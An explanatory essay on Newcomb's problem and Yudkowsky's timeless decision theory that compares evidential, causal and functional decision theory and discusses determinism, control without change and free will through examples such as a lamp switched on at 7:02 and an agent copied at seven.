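# Timeless control: how a decision could settle what a predictor has already put in a box

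## Newcomb's problem and the claim that a choice can settle a box already filled

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. A being that is very good at forecasting people's choices, called the Predictor (or "Omega" in many sources), sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both boxes, which they call two-boxing. The Predictor put the million in box B if it forecast that you would take only box B, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. It then went away, so the contents of box B are fixed before you begin to choose.

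The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to wide attention in 1969. Most debate since has been about which choice is rational. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added an unusual claim in writings from 2008 to 2010. He agrees that nothing you do can change what is in the box, but he holds that your way of deciding determines what is in it and that you should choose accordingly.

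### The case for each answer

The payoffs are these:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the version that Yudkowsky tells in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), the Predictor has been right on all 100 occasions that anyone has observed. It need not be nearly so good. Let p be the probability that it forecasts correctly, and suppose for now that it does equally well with people who take one box and people who take two. The average winnings are then:

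One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

If the Predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. The averages are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, where p is the Predictor's accuracy. One-boxers therefore average more whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

The threshold is close to one half because the sure prize is much smaller than the uncertain one. It equals one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one, so with $500,000 in box A it would rise to 0.75. If the Predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.001 for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. A Predictor that forecasts "one box" for everybody is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so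 its accuracies add up to exactly 1 and you do better to take both boxes.

The argument for two-boxing does not use p. If box B is empty, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 and taking only B gets you nothing. If box B is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking only B gets you $1,000,000. You do not know which case you are in, but in either case you are $1,000 better off with both. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it pays more in every possible state of the world.

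Dominance reasoning can fail when a choice affects which of the cases it considers will occur. A student might argue that she will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in either case she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema than at her desk. Her argument fails because studying affects whether she passes. Two-boxers reply that Newcomb's problem is different, since the Predictor has gone and the choice has no effect on the box. One-boxers point out that the choice and the contents go together nearly every time, as studying and passing do. Both observations are correct. The two sides disagree about whether dominance reasoning requires the cases to be causally or probabilistically independent of the choice.

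One-boxers also ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. The philosopher James Joyce answers through two characters, Irene, who refuses the thousand, and Rachel, who takes it. Rachel admits that she would be richer if she were the type to refuse. But the Predictor knew she wasn't, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She can wish she had Irene's options without approving of the decision to refuse the thousand.

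Yudkowsky quotes this passage and rejects it. He can imagine a being that rewards people for something other than their choice, such as carrying a certain gene, or deciding by listing their options in English and taking the last one alphabetically. But Newcomb's Predictor pays everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that choice, so Rachel envies only a choice she could make herself. Joyce and Yudkowsky disagree about what counts as Rachel's circumstances. Joyce includes her type, as a fact she has to work around. Yudkowsky thinks the only thing about her type that the Predictor cares about is what she will choose.

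Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. Nozick reported in 1969, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, that the people he asked split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers again in 2020, in the latest PhilPapers survey. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 of the 1,785 respondents gave an answer. Of these, 31% accepted or leaned toward one box, 39% toward two, and about 31% answered in some other way (a few respondents endorsed more than one answer). The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

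Specialists favour two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the data, reports that of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% (about 35 people) favoured two boxes and 21% (about 10) favoured one. The commentary's author thinks the decision theorists are badly wrong. Their preference is some evidence for two-boxing, but it is hard to know how much, because a poll cannot separate what people learned by studying the problem from what drew them to the field.

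### Two formulas for the value of an act

The two camps have each turned their answer into a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives both as formulas for the expected utility of an act, which is the average value of its possible outcomes with each outcome weighted by a probability. With *a* for the act, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for how much the agent values that outcome, they are:

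EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

Σ adds up the terms for all the outcomes. The two formulas differ only in their probabilities. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability you would give to the outcome on learning that you had done the act. P(*a* □→ *o*) is the probability that the outcome would come about if you did the act. The arrow marks a counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if something were different.

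In Newcomb's problem, learning that you took one box would make you p confident that box B was full, and learning that you took both would make you only 1 − p confident. Putting those numbers into the EDT formula gives the calculation above, so EDT recommends one-boxing whenever p is over 0.5005. CDT uses the same probability, q, that box B is full for both acts, because neither act affects what is in the box. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, which is the dominance argument again.

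### Causal diagrams and interventions

The two formulas mostly agree in everyday decisions. They differ only when the causes form a particular pattern, which a causal diagram makes easy to see. The diagram has a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Yudkowsky takes his version from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with a standard example about a wet sidewalk. The season affects how often it rains and how often the garden sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

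Suppose half the days fall in the dry season and half in the rainy season. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of rainy-season days. If you see the sprinkler running, the probability that it is the dry season rises from 50% to 80%, so the probability of rain that day is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

Now suppose you switch the sprinkler on yourself, without regard to the season. That it is running is then no evidence about the season, so the two seasons are still equally likely and the probability of rain is 35%. Pearl calls this an intervention. You set one node by hand, erase the arrows that lead into it, and recompute only what lies downstream. The sidewalk still gets wet, but the season is upstream, so its probabilities don't change.

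EDT uses probabilities that come from conditioning on what you see, while CDT uses those that come from intervening. In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the top node is the state of your mind when the Predictor studied you. One path runs from it through the forecast to the contents of box B, and another runs to your act. When CDT intervenes on the act, it removes the arrow from your mind to the act, and this breaks the only connection between the act and the box.

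*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a post from the online discussion of Yudkowsky's theory, locates CDT's error at this cut. In the calculation, a person about to take both boxes assigns box B its base rate of being full, as if the choice had no connection with the mind that the Predictor examined. That is a poor forecast when every earlier two-boxer has found the box empty. A causal decision theorist can answer that q was not meant as a forecast for two-boxers. Joyce's Rachel fully expects box B to be empty, and takes both boxes because the thousand is worth having at any value of q. This reply shows that CDT does not make its followers believe something false, but it leaves open whether the act was the right place to cut.

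### The timeless claim

Yudkowsky keeps the same diagram and the same kind of intervention, but he intervenes on the output of your decision procedure, the abstract computation that turns your situation into a choice. Both the Predictor's forecast and your act depend on that output.

The claim is that your decision procedure *determines* what is in box B without ever changing it. The contents are already fixed when you deliberate, but they depend on the forecast, and the forecast depends on what your procedure outputs when it faces these two boxes. You carry out that procedure by deciding. If it outputs "one box", box B is full, and if it outputs "both", box B is empty, so you should choose the output that goes with a full box. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky states the rule as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you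 implement".

Yudkowsky denies that this involves backward causation, with some influence running from your choice back to the Predictor. He illustrates how two distant things can agree without such influence by imagining a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, each multiplying 123 by 456. When you learn that the one on Mars displays 56,088, you know at once what the one on Venus displays, before light could have travelled between them, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. On the timeless view, your choice and the Predictor's forecast are related in the same way, since both depend on one computation. The comparison works best if the Predictor works through your reasoning in roughly as much detail as you do.

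The timeless claim holds only where the fixed fact depends on the output of the decision procedure. This distinguishes it from EDT, though a critic who grants the argument so far might say that one-boxing is then no more than good news. In the sprinkler example, someone who wants a dry afternoon and knows only the figures above would be glad to hear that the sprinkler is on, because rain is less likely on such days. But it would be foolish to switch it on for that reason, because the sprinkler's use depends on the season, which doesn't depend on how anyone decides. Similarly, suppose a Predictor goes by your place of birth rather than your reasoning, and is right 60% of the time. The break-even calculation still favours one-boxing, but the timeless argument does not apply, because your birthplace would be the same whatever your procedure yielded.

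Timeless control also differs from making a promise in advance. If you can bind yourself to one-box before the Predictor examines you, the binding is an ordinary cause of the forecast, and Yudkowsky notes that even causal decision theorists agree you should do it. The timeless claim is that people should one-box even if they made no promise and first hear of the game when the boxes are in front of them. Yudkowsky regards precommitment as a burdensome second best, needed only if an agent expects to choose badly when the time comes. His 2010 paper uses an imagined agent named Gloria to distinguish his view from both precommitment and physical influence on the box.

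### How the claim developed

Newcomb's problem led Yudkowsky to look for a new decision theory, but he published the result piecemeal. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* he wrote that he had a theory but would need a small book to explain it, and he argued for one-boxing on the ground that rational agents should win. He did not say then that the choice determined the box's contents. When his imaginary opponent objected that a one-boxer must believe the choice affects the box, he answered that he could just take box B, whatever he believed about that.

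The language of control comes from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Control* (June 2008), which is about how people can control the future if physics fixes the whole course of events. Yudkowsky answers that people determine what happens without changing it. The essay does not discuss Newcomb's boxes.

He set out the main ingredients of the theory in August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reply to Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion. Dai had asked why he had not said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the output of a known computation. In the reply, he lists *Timeless Control* among the posts in which he had already explained parts of the theory without mentioning it, and says the theory solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also admits gaps in the theory, including the lack of a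 general method for drawing the diagram when one computation reasons about another without running it exactly, as a Predictor may well do. The long paper followed in 2010.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a successor called functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT supposes that a certain mathematical function gives a different output for the present situation than it actually does. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical post from 2018, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out probabilities under a supposition that is mathematically false, which they identify as the theory's main open question. The post suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who makes this choice in this problem. Agents of that kind could exist, so you don't have to imagine anything impossible.

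## The lamp at 7:02: controlling what never changes

In *Timeless Control*, Yudkowsky uses a lamp to explain how control can exist without change. The lamp is off at 7:00 a.m. You flip the switch at 7:01, and at 7:02 the lamp is fully bright. The lamp has changed, because it was off at one time and on at another.

The lamp at exactly 7:02 does not change, because that morning has only one 7:02 and the lamp has only one state at that moment. Yudkowsky uses a similar example in his 2010 paper, where an egg may change between seven o'clock and eight, but the egg at eight does not change.

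You still control whether the lamp is on at 7:02. It is on because you flipped the switch, and it would have been off if you hadn't. So you can control something that never changes. You *change* a thing when you make it differ from one time to another, and you *determine* it when its one value depends on what you do. By flipping the switch, you changed the lamp and determined its state at 7:02.

The philosopher David Lewis had already drawn much the same distinction in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He argues that, strictly speaking, we can change neither the past nor the future. If "the state of the lamp at 7:02, as of 7:00" means anything, it means the state of the lamp at 7:02, and nobody can make that differ from itself. When people speak loosely of changing the future, they mean acting so that it turns out one way when it would have turned out another had they acted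 differently. Lewis is happy to call this making a difference, but the difference is between what happens and what would otherwise have happened, so the future is never first one way and then another.

### A second time, and a third

Changing the lamp at 7:02 itself from off to on would require a second dimension of time, which Yudkowsky calls meta-time, over which the moments of ordinary time could change. The lamp at 7:02 would be off at 3:00 meta-time and on at 3:01 meta-time. But the lamp at 7:02 would also have only one state at 3:00 meta-time, so changing that state would require a third dimension of time, and so on. If control required changing a single moment, nobody could control anything, however many dimensions of time there were.

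A second dimension of time is not impossible in itself. An essay in the magazine Berfrois explains that a time can't go from being one way to being another, because no time exists at more than one time. But it allows that a single time could exist at several points of a second temporal dimension. In *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky describes how a computer could simulate a universe with a changeable history by saving copies of the universe's state. A simulated lamp might be off at 7:02 on the first run. The computer could then restore an earlier copy, alter it and run it forward, so that the lamp was on at 7:02 on the second run. The computer's clock, outside the simulation, would order the two runs. Goddu (2021), in *Changing, Annulling and Otherwising the Past*, notes that a growing number of models support the logical possibility of changing the past.

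But a second time would not help the person who wanted more control. The lamp at 7:02 on the second run has one state, which depends on the alteration and never changes. Someone who is satisfied with that has accepted control without change one level up, so it is hard to see why they should reject it for an ordinary lamp.

### The block universe and the Determinator

Doubts about control usually come from determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time together fix its state at every other time. Many people find this more troubling when they also picture the universe as a block, with all of its times laid out together. Ismael traces the block picture to relativity in *The Open Universe*. People used to imagine the universe as spread out in space and unfolding in time, with a fixed past and an open future. Relativity replaced this with a single four-dimensional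 arrangement of events. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no universal "now" at which the future could come into existence.

"Before" and "already" describe relations between events inside the block, where 7:02 comes after 7:01. The block as a whole has no date and doesn't last for any length of time. Yudkowsky thinks you mix up these two points of view if you picture the block hanging motionless in front of you, with the lamp at 7:02 already shining in it before you have decided anything. The only time that passes in that picture is your own as you watch.

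He suggests that people who find determinism threatening have something like a "Determinator" in mind. At 6:00 the Determinator writes down what you will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether the lamp will be on at 7:02. A causal diagram of this would have arrows from the Determinator to your choice and to the lamp, but none between the choice and the lamp. The season, the sprinkler and the rain have the same structure. Intervening on the choice would not change the lamp. This diagram is wrong, but a fatalist who says that leaving the switch alone would have made no difference is reasoning correctly from it.

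In the correct diagram, the arrows form a chain from the early morning to your flipping the switch, and from there to the lamp. Both diagrams are compatible with a fully fixed future, and both have the lamp on at 7:02. They differ about what would have happened otherwise:

| What you suppose | If a Determinator wrote both events | If the events form a chain |
|---|---|---|
| The early morning is the same, but you leave the switch alone | The lamp is on | The lamp is off |
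| The early morning is different, but you still flip the switch and the lamp still works | The lamp may be on or off | The lamp is on |

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for preferring the chain. First, causes act on what is next to them in space and time, whereas a Determinator at 6:00 would have to reach 7:02 without going through anything in between. Second, you can't calculate the future from the past without also calculating something just like the present.

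The point about calculation doesn't always hold. You can use a formula to find where an ideal pendulum will be in an hour without working out where it will be in half an hour. But if you catch the pendulum after half an hour, it won't be where the formula predicted at the end of the hour. Skipping a step in the calculation doesn't remove that step from the chain of causes, so the case for the chain rests on how causes act and on what interventions do.

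### A world in which choice would be idle

The Determinator's diagram would be right in a world that Yudkowsky imagines in the 2010 paper. In that world, an alien Author writes a novel and has it re-enacted, with machinery that forces events back to the plot if they stray. Suppose the lamp is on at 7:02 in the novel. If a character somehow failed to flip the switch, the machinery would light the lamp anyway. The characters might agonise over the switch just as you do, but the lamp would not depend on what they decided.

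Our world has no such machinery, as far as anyone can tell. If you leave a switch alone, nothing else turns on the lamp. Yudkowsky contrasts a static painting with a crystal. A painter can change one corner of a canvas and leave the rest as it was, but in a crystal the arrangement at each point has to fit the arrangement beside it. A deterministic universe is fixed like a crystal, with each part related by law to its neighbours, and your choices are among those parts.

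The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in an interview with Reason that "fatalism is determinism with you left out." What happens depends on what you do, and what you do depends on what you know. He thought people should stop equating determinism with inevitability, because "inevitable" means unavoidable, and animals in a deterministic world can be very good at avoiding things. An animal that sees a falling branch and jumps aside has avoided it, even if physics fixed both the fall and the jump.

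### Why it feels as if the future changes

People often feel that they have changed the future, and Yudkowsky accounts for this with the idea of a *future-in-isolation*. The future-in-isolation of some part of the world at a given moment is what would happen to it if nothing outside acted on it. If a rock is rolling down a hill, its future-in-isolation is to reach the bottom. If you then stop the rock and walk away, its future-in-isolation is to stay where it is, though someone else may later set it rolling again.

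A future-in-isolation can change, because it is a property that a thing has at a particular time. At 7:00 the lamp and its wiring, left alone, would be dark at 7:02. Just after you flip the switch, they would, left alone, be bright at 7:02. So what would happen at 7:02 without further interference changed between 7:00 and 7:01, but what does happen at 7:02 didn't change.

Scrooge's story in *A Christmas Carol* has the same structure. The last ghost shows him his own neglected corpse and a family mourning Tiny Tim, and he begs for assurance that he can still change these "shadows" by living differently. Philosophy Now's *The Free Will of Ebenezer Scrooge* points out that this possibility of change sets the story apart from fatalistic tales, in which people are warned of a calamity they cannot escape. The shadows are Scrooge's future-in-isolation, what will happen if nothing alters his ways.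 The fatalistic tales are closer to the re-enacted novel.

One reader of *Timeless Control* asked how much of the world the isolation is supposed to leave out. If you isolate the rock and the hill from everything else, there is no planet to pull the rock down, so it will not roll. A future-in-isolation therefore depends partly on where someone chooses to draw the boundary when describing the world. This does little harm when the purpose is to explain a feeling, since people who imagine how things would go without them normally leave out their own next action and keep the planet.

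Nothing can change the future of the universe as a whole from outside, because nothing is outside it. This would be true even if free will acted on physics from outside, because the universe would then consist of physics and free will together, and that larger system would have one future.

### What it means that you could have done otherwise

If physics determined that you would flip the switch, it seems you could not have left it alone. Yudkowsky addresses this problem in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) by asking what a simple planning program does when it looks for a way to reach a goal.

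One method, forward chaining, starts from the present situation and builds a collection of situations the program has found a way to reach. If there are known routes from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, the program adds Berkeley to the collection. Every plan begins with an action, so the program must treat all its available actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. It supposes each action in turn, without carrying it out, and works out what would follow. Then it selects an action that leads to the goal.

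Yudkowsky thinks human brains do something similar, and that the feeling that you could do a thing is what it is like to have labelled it reachable. In the case of the lamp, you imagine flipping the switch and foresee light, then imagine leaving it alone and foresee darkness. You want light, so you flip it. You can't save time by considering only the action you will take, because you don't know which one that is until you have compared them. The process can be fully deterministic even though you have to consider actions you will never take.

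John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had worked out a similar view in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). He proposes that a deterministic mechanism makes the choice but uses a non-deterministic theory to generate the options. On this account, the sense of having free will comes from being able to observe the stage at which several options are under consideration.

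On this account, you could jump off a cliff, in the sense that you would go over if you chose to, even though it may be physically impossible that you will jump, because your brain will never make that choice. People use "could" in another sense when they say they could have a heart attack at any time. They mean there is some chance of it, not that they could have one whenever they wanted.

A commenter on *Possibility and Could-ness* objected that a person deliberating is like a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is running on autoplay. Another replied that nothing the child does affects the character on the screen, whereas what your brain does nearly always causes what your body does. That reply seems right. The autoplay game is another case of the Determinator's diagram, with the child's efforts and the character's movements going on side by side. But if you deliberated differently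 about the lamp, your hand might well stay at your side.

### Does this amount to free will?

*Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky goes further and suggests the name "Requiredism" for his view that control requires determinism, at least in the parts of the world that you control. If the lamp came on at random regardless of the switch, you would have no control over it. A person is part of the physical world, so asking whether you or physics lit the lamp is like asking whether your hand or your fingers picked up a cup. He thinks people miss the need for determinism because they picture "Me" and "Physics" as rival causes of the future, so that whatever physics fixes is taken away from them.

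Incompatibilists have a stronger argument than the one about rival causes. Vallicella lays it out in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the distant past completely fix whether I go or stay. Neither is up to me, so whether I go or stay is not up to me either, and an action that is not up to me is not free.

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky answers that this asks people to be the ultimate source of their choices, which nobody could be. Suppose you run into a burning orphanage to save a child, which you wouldn't have done if your parents hadn't taught you to help others. He denies that this means your parents made the decision. Someone with exactly your present brain would have gone in regardless of their upbringing, and events have long histories of causes, none of which is the single true cause. To be the ultimate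 source of your choice, you would have to have created your own character without being influenced by it first, and he doesn't see how you could do that even with a time machine.

An incompatibilist can agree that nobody could meet this standard and conclude that nobody is free. Yudkowsky gives another argument in *Timeless Control*, again using the orphanage. Suppose you rescued three toddlers at 6:30 and it is now 7:30. Your choice and its result are now fixed, but nobody would withdraw their praise for that reason. He asks why being fixed should spoil a future choice if it does not spoil a past one. The argument works against anyone who thinks that a settled outcome alone rules out freedom. It is weaker against the consequence argument, whose defender can say that you deserve praise at 7:30 only if nothing had settled your choice before 6:30.

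Timeless control doesn't depend on who is right about this. You can doubt that anyone has the kind of freedom that praise and blame require and still agree that the lamp is on at 7:02 because you flipped the switch. A fixed future can depend on your choices, which gives you a reason to choose carefully.

### Whether anyone believed in changing the future

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had refuted a view nobody holds. One replied to *Timeless Control* that when people talk about the future changing, they mean what is likely to happen in a future that doesn't exist yet. Another, responding to *The Ultimate Source*, said nobody had ever doubted that people have this sort of local control.

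A few philosophers do hold something like the refuted view. *Vacillating time* (Effingham 2021) discusses "future vacillators", who believe that it is sometimes true that something will happen and later true that it will not. But the readers are right that most people don't hold this view. Someone who says a new job changed her future means that her life was heading one way and is now heading another, which is what Yudkowsky's future-in-isolation describes.

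The best reply is that people can be misled by the strict sense of "change" without believing that they can change anything in that sense. They reason that the future is fixed, so they can't change it, so they have no control over it. The first inference holds only if changing the future means making a single moment go from one state to another, while the second holds only if it means making a difference to what happens. The mistake is easy to miss because "change" can mean either. The blog post *Ditching Dualism #10*, for example, infers from strict physical law that we have no opportunity to choose the path that events take and are "participant–spectators" in the universe.

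In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky therefore proposes dropping the word "change" when talking about single moments and speaking only of what determines them. He is thinking of Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers often say that you can't change the contents of box B. That is true, but you can't change the lamp's state at 7:02 either, and you still control it. So the fact that the contents never change doesn't by itself show that they don't depend on your choice.

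### Why the lamp is not yet the box

Two-boxers have a better argument, which the lamp example does not answer. The lamp's state at 7:02 depends on your flipping the switch because the switch causes the lamp to light a moment later. Causal decision theorists accept this, but they point out that your choice has no such effect on the contents of box B. For them, the box is like the lamp at 7:00, which was off and would still have been off if you had never touched the switch.

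Lewis also holds that past and future are equally unchangeable, but that the future depends on what we do now and the past does not. He admits that people sometimes reason as if the past depended on the present. If Jim is proud and quarrelled with Jack yesterday, we may say that if Jim asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. But Lewis thinks that we ordinarily hold the past fixed when we ask what would have happened, and would say that Jim had somehow swallowed his pride. So you can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the lamp and still take both boxes. To show that we control the contents of box B in the same way, Yudkowsky has to show that an earlier fact can depend on a later choice that doesn't cause it. He tries to do this with an agent copied at seven who chooses at eight.

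## An agent copied at seven who chooses at eight

Yudkowsky gives an example of an earlier fact that depends on a later choice. At 7:00, experimenters make an exact copy of an agent named Andy. They offer the copy Newcomb's two boxes, then fill box B or leave it empty depending on what the copy takes. At 8:00, Andy makes his own choice, too late to affect the box. But he and the copy reason the same way from the same starting point, so they will make the same choice. Yudkowsky concludes that the contents of the box depend on the result of that reasoning.

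He leads up to this with another pair of distant calculators, like the ones on Mars and Venus.

### Two calculators and an unknown product

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. They will show their answers at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them first. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone you trust says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

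In an ordinary causal diagram, if two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they have a common cause. Once you know all about that cause, the correlation disappears. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. In each place, someone rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two totals are correlated, but once you know the number on the slips, learning one total doesn't help you predict the other any better.

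The calculators don't follow this rule. Even if they came from the same factory, you already know everything about their state when they left it, so the two screens should be independent under the rule. The probability that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 50% × 50%, or 25%. But you know this won't happen unless one of them breaks.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with bets. You wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the screens differ in that way, though it would be worth $25 if they were independent. You should pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168, because one of the two is bound to happen. If the screens were independent, you would have only a 75% chance of winning, and the ticket would be worth less than $1.60.

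Knowing where the calculators came from doesn't help, because you already have all the facts about them and are missing only a consequence of those facts. Someone who could see every consequence of what she knew would have worked out the product from her inspection, which would have removed the uncertainty common to both screens.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen, so that it behaves like a common cause. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can learn its value from anything it points to, such as either screen or a pocket calculator. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working on another multiplication. If two showed 56,088 and one showed 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence about the true product, as you would the reports of three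 witnesses to an accident. He claims only that uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause, not that the product physically acts on the circuits.

A common origin isn't necessary. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. You could still read one to find out what the other shows. They say both displays *subjunctively depend* on the function the calculators compute. A coincidence doesn't create this dependence. Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

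### A node for the output of Andy's reasoning

Andy must be someone others can copy exactly and run again, such as a human mind transferred to a computer, and they must be able to reproduce his surroundings too. Yudkowsky thinks this might one day be possible, and he offers it as an answer to philosophers who say Newcomb's problem is logically impossible.

Before Andy chooses, a recording tells him truthfully that the experimenters have already filled box B or left it empty. The copy hears the same recording, although in its case the experimenters haven't yet done either. The experimenters have to deceive the copy because it and Andy carry out the same computation only if they receive the same inputs. A computation, in Yudkowsky's sense, includes its inputs and so has only one output, whereas an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", gives different outputs for different inputs. If the recording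 told the copy that it was a copy, it and Andy could choose differently without either making a mistake.

The diagram of Andy's case has five nodes:

| Node | What it stands for | Where its arrows lead |
|---|---|---|
| Andy at 7:00 | The state that the experimenters copy | The copy's choice and Andy's choice |
| The output | What Andy's reasoning concludes after the recording | The copy's choice and Andy's choice |
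| The copy's choice | Which boxes the copy takes | Box B |
| Box B | Full or empty | (none) |
| Andy's choice | Which boxes Andy takes at 8:00 | (none) |

No arrow runs from Andy's choice to the copy or to box B, so the diagram contains no backward causation. The output node plays the same role as the product of 678 and 987. Without it, the diagram would imply that someone who knew everything about Andy at 7:00 should treat his choice and the copy's as independent. But if that person couldn't work out what Andy would do, they would still expect the two choices to match.

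Yudkowsky calls this a timeless decision diagram. He stresses that you can use it without accepting his decision theory, because by itself it shows only what to expect. If you think there is a 60% chance that Andy will take only box B, you should think there is a 60% chance that the box is full. Causal decision theorists already reason like this about other people, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how to reason when the choice is their own. Yudkowsky imagines one of them, Bob, who has watched the Predictor get a thousand games right. When Bob sees the next player take only box B, he expects it to contain a million dollars.

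### What the two theories calculate

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you suppose in turn that the computation you are now carrying out has each of its possible outputs. For each one you work out what else would be true, and you choose the output with the best results. As a formula:

TDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(this computation outputs *a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

This is the CDT formula, except that "this computation outputs *a*" has replaced the act *a*.

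Andy first takes his state at 7:00 as given. His genes and upbringing affect his decision only through that state, so once it is given, they make no further difference. He then sets the output node to "only box B". The copy takes only box B, the experimenters fill it, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. Next he sets the node to "both". The copy takes both, the experimenters leave box B empty, and Andy leaves with $1,000. He prefers the million, so he and the copy both output "only box B".

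A causal decision theorist in Andy's place sets the node for his own choice, which has no arrow to the box. He gives the box the same probability, *q*, of being full in both cases:

| | TDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, as before, while TDT favours taking only box B by $999,000.

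To reason about its own output, Andy's computation needs only a label for that output, to which it can assign each possible value in turn. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a standard theorem in the theory of computation shows how to write programs that refer to themselves in this way. The computation therefore doesn't have to run itself to find out what it outputs, a process that would never finish.

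They also deny that the dominance argument independently supports CDT. Taking both boxes dominates if you hold the prediction fixed while you vary the act, but switching from one box to two makes you poorer if you hold fixed the match between prediction and act. Each way of imagining the alternatives has its own kind of dominance, so you can't use dominance to decide which way is correct.

In Andy's case, though, even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to take only box B. The copy hears the same recording as Andy, so Andy can't tell whether he is Andy or the copy. Suppose he thinks the two are equally likely and, whichever he is, wants the real Andy to be rich. If he is the copy, taking only box B causes the experimenters to put in $1,000,000. If he is Andy, it costs him $1,000. Taking only box B therefore gains the real Andy $499,500 on average, counting only what the choice causes.

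The argument fails if the copy doesn't care about Andy's bank account, or if the Predictor forecasts Andy's choice without creating a copy that Andy might be. So it doesn't make CDT a one-boxing theory in general. But it means that not all of the strong pull many people feel toward one-boxing against an exact copy is evidence for timeless control.

### Whether CDT imagines a contradiction

When Bob considers taking only box B, he reasons that the Predictor has already foreseen that he is a two-boxer, so the box would be empty. If the Predictor used a copy, Bob is imagining that the copy's reasoning led to "both" while his own leads to "only box B". Yudkowsky objects that this is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

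Yudkowsky doesn't object to imagining something impossible if you don't know it's impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if it were false. Once they had the proof, they could derive a contradiction from supposing it false, and anything follows from a contradiction. He thinks Bob's imagined world also leads to a contradiction, and that Bob is in a position to see this.

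But TDT also involves imagining impossible worlds, as Yudkowsky admits. Andy's computation has only one output. If that output is "only box B", a world in which it is "both" is as impossible as a world in which 678 and 987 have a different product. A timeless agent imagines one such world for every option she rejects. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that she doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. She may have a good guess, but while there is any chance that more thought will change her answer, she doesn't know her decision as a logical fact.

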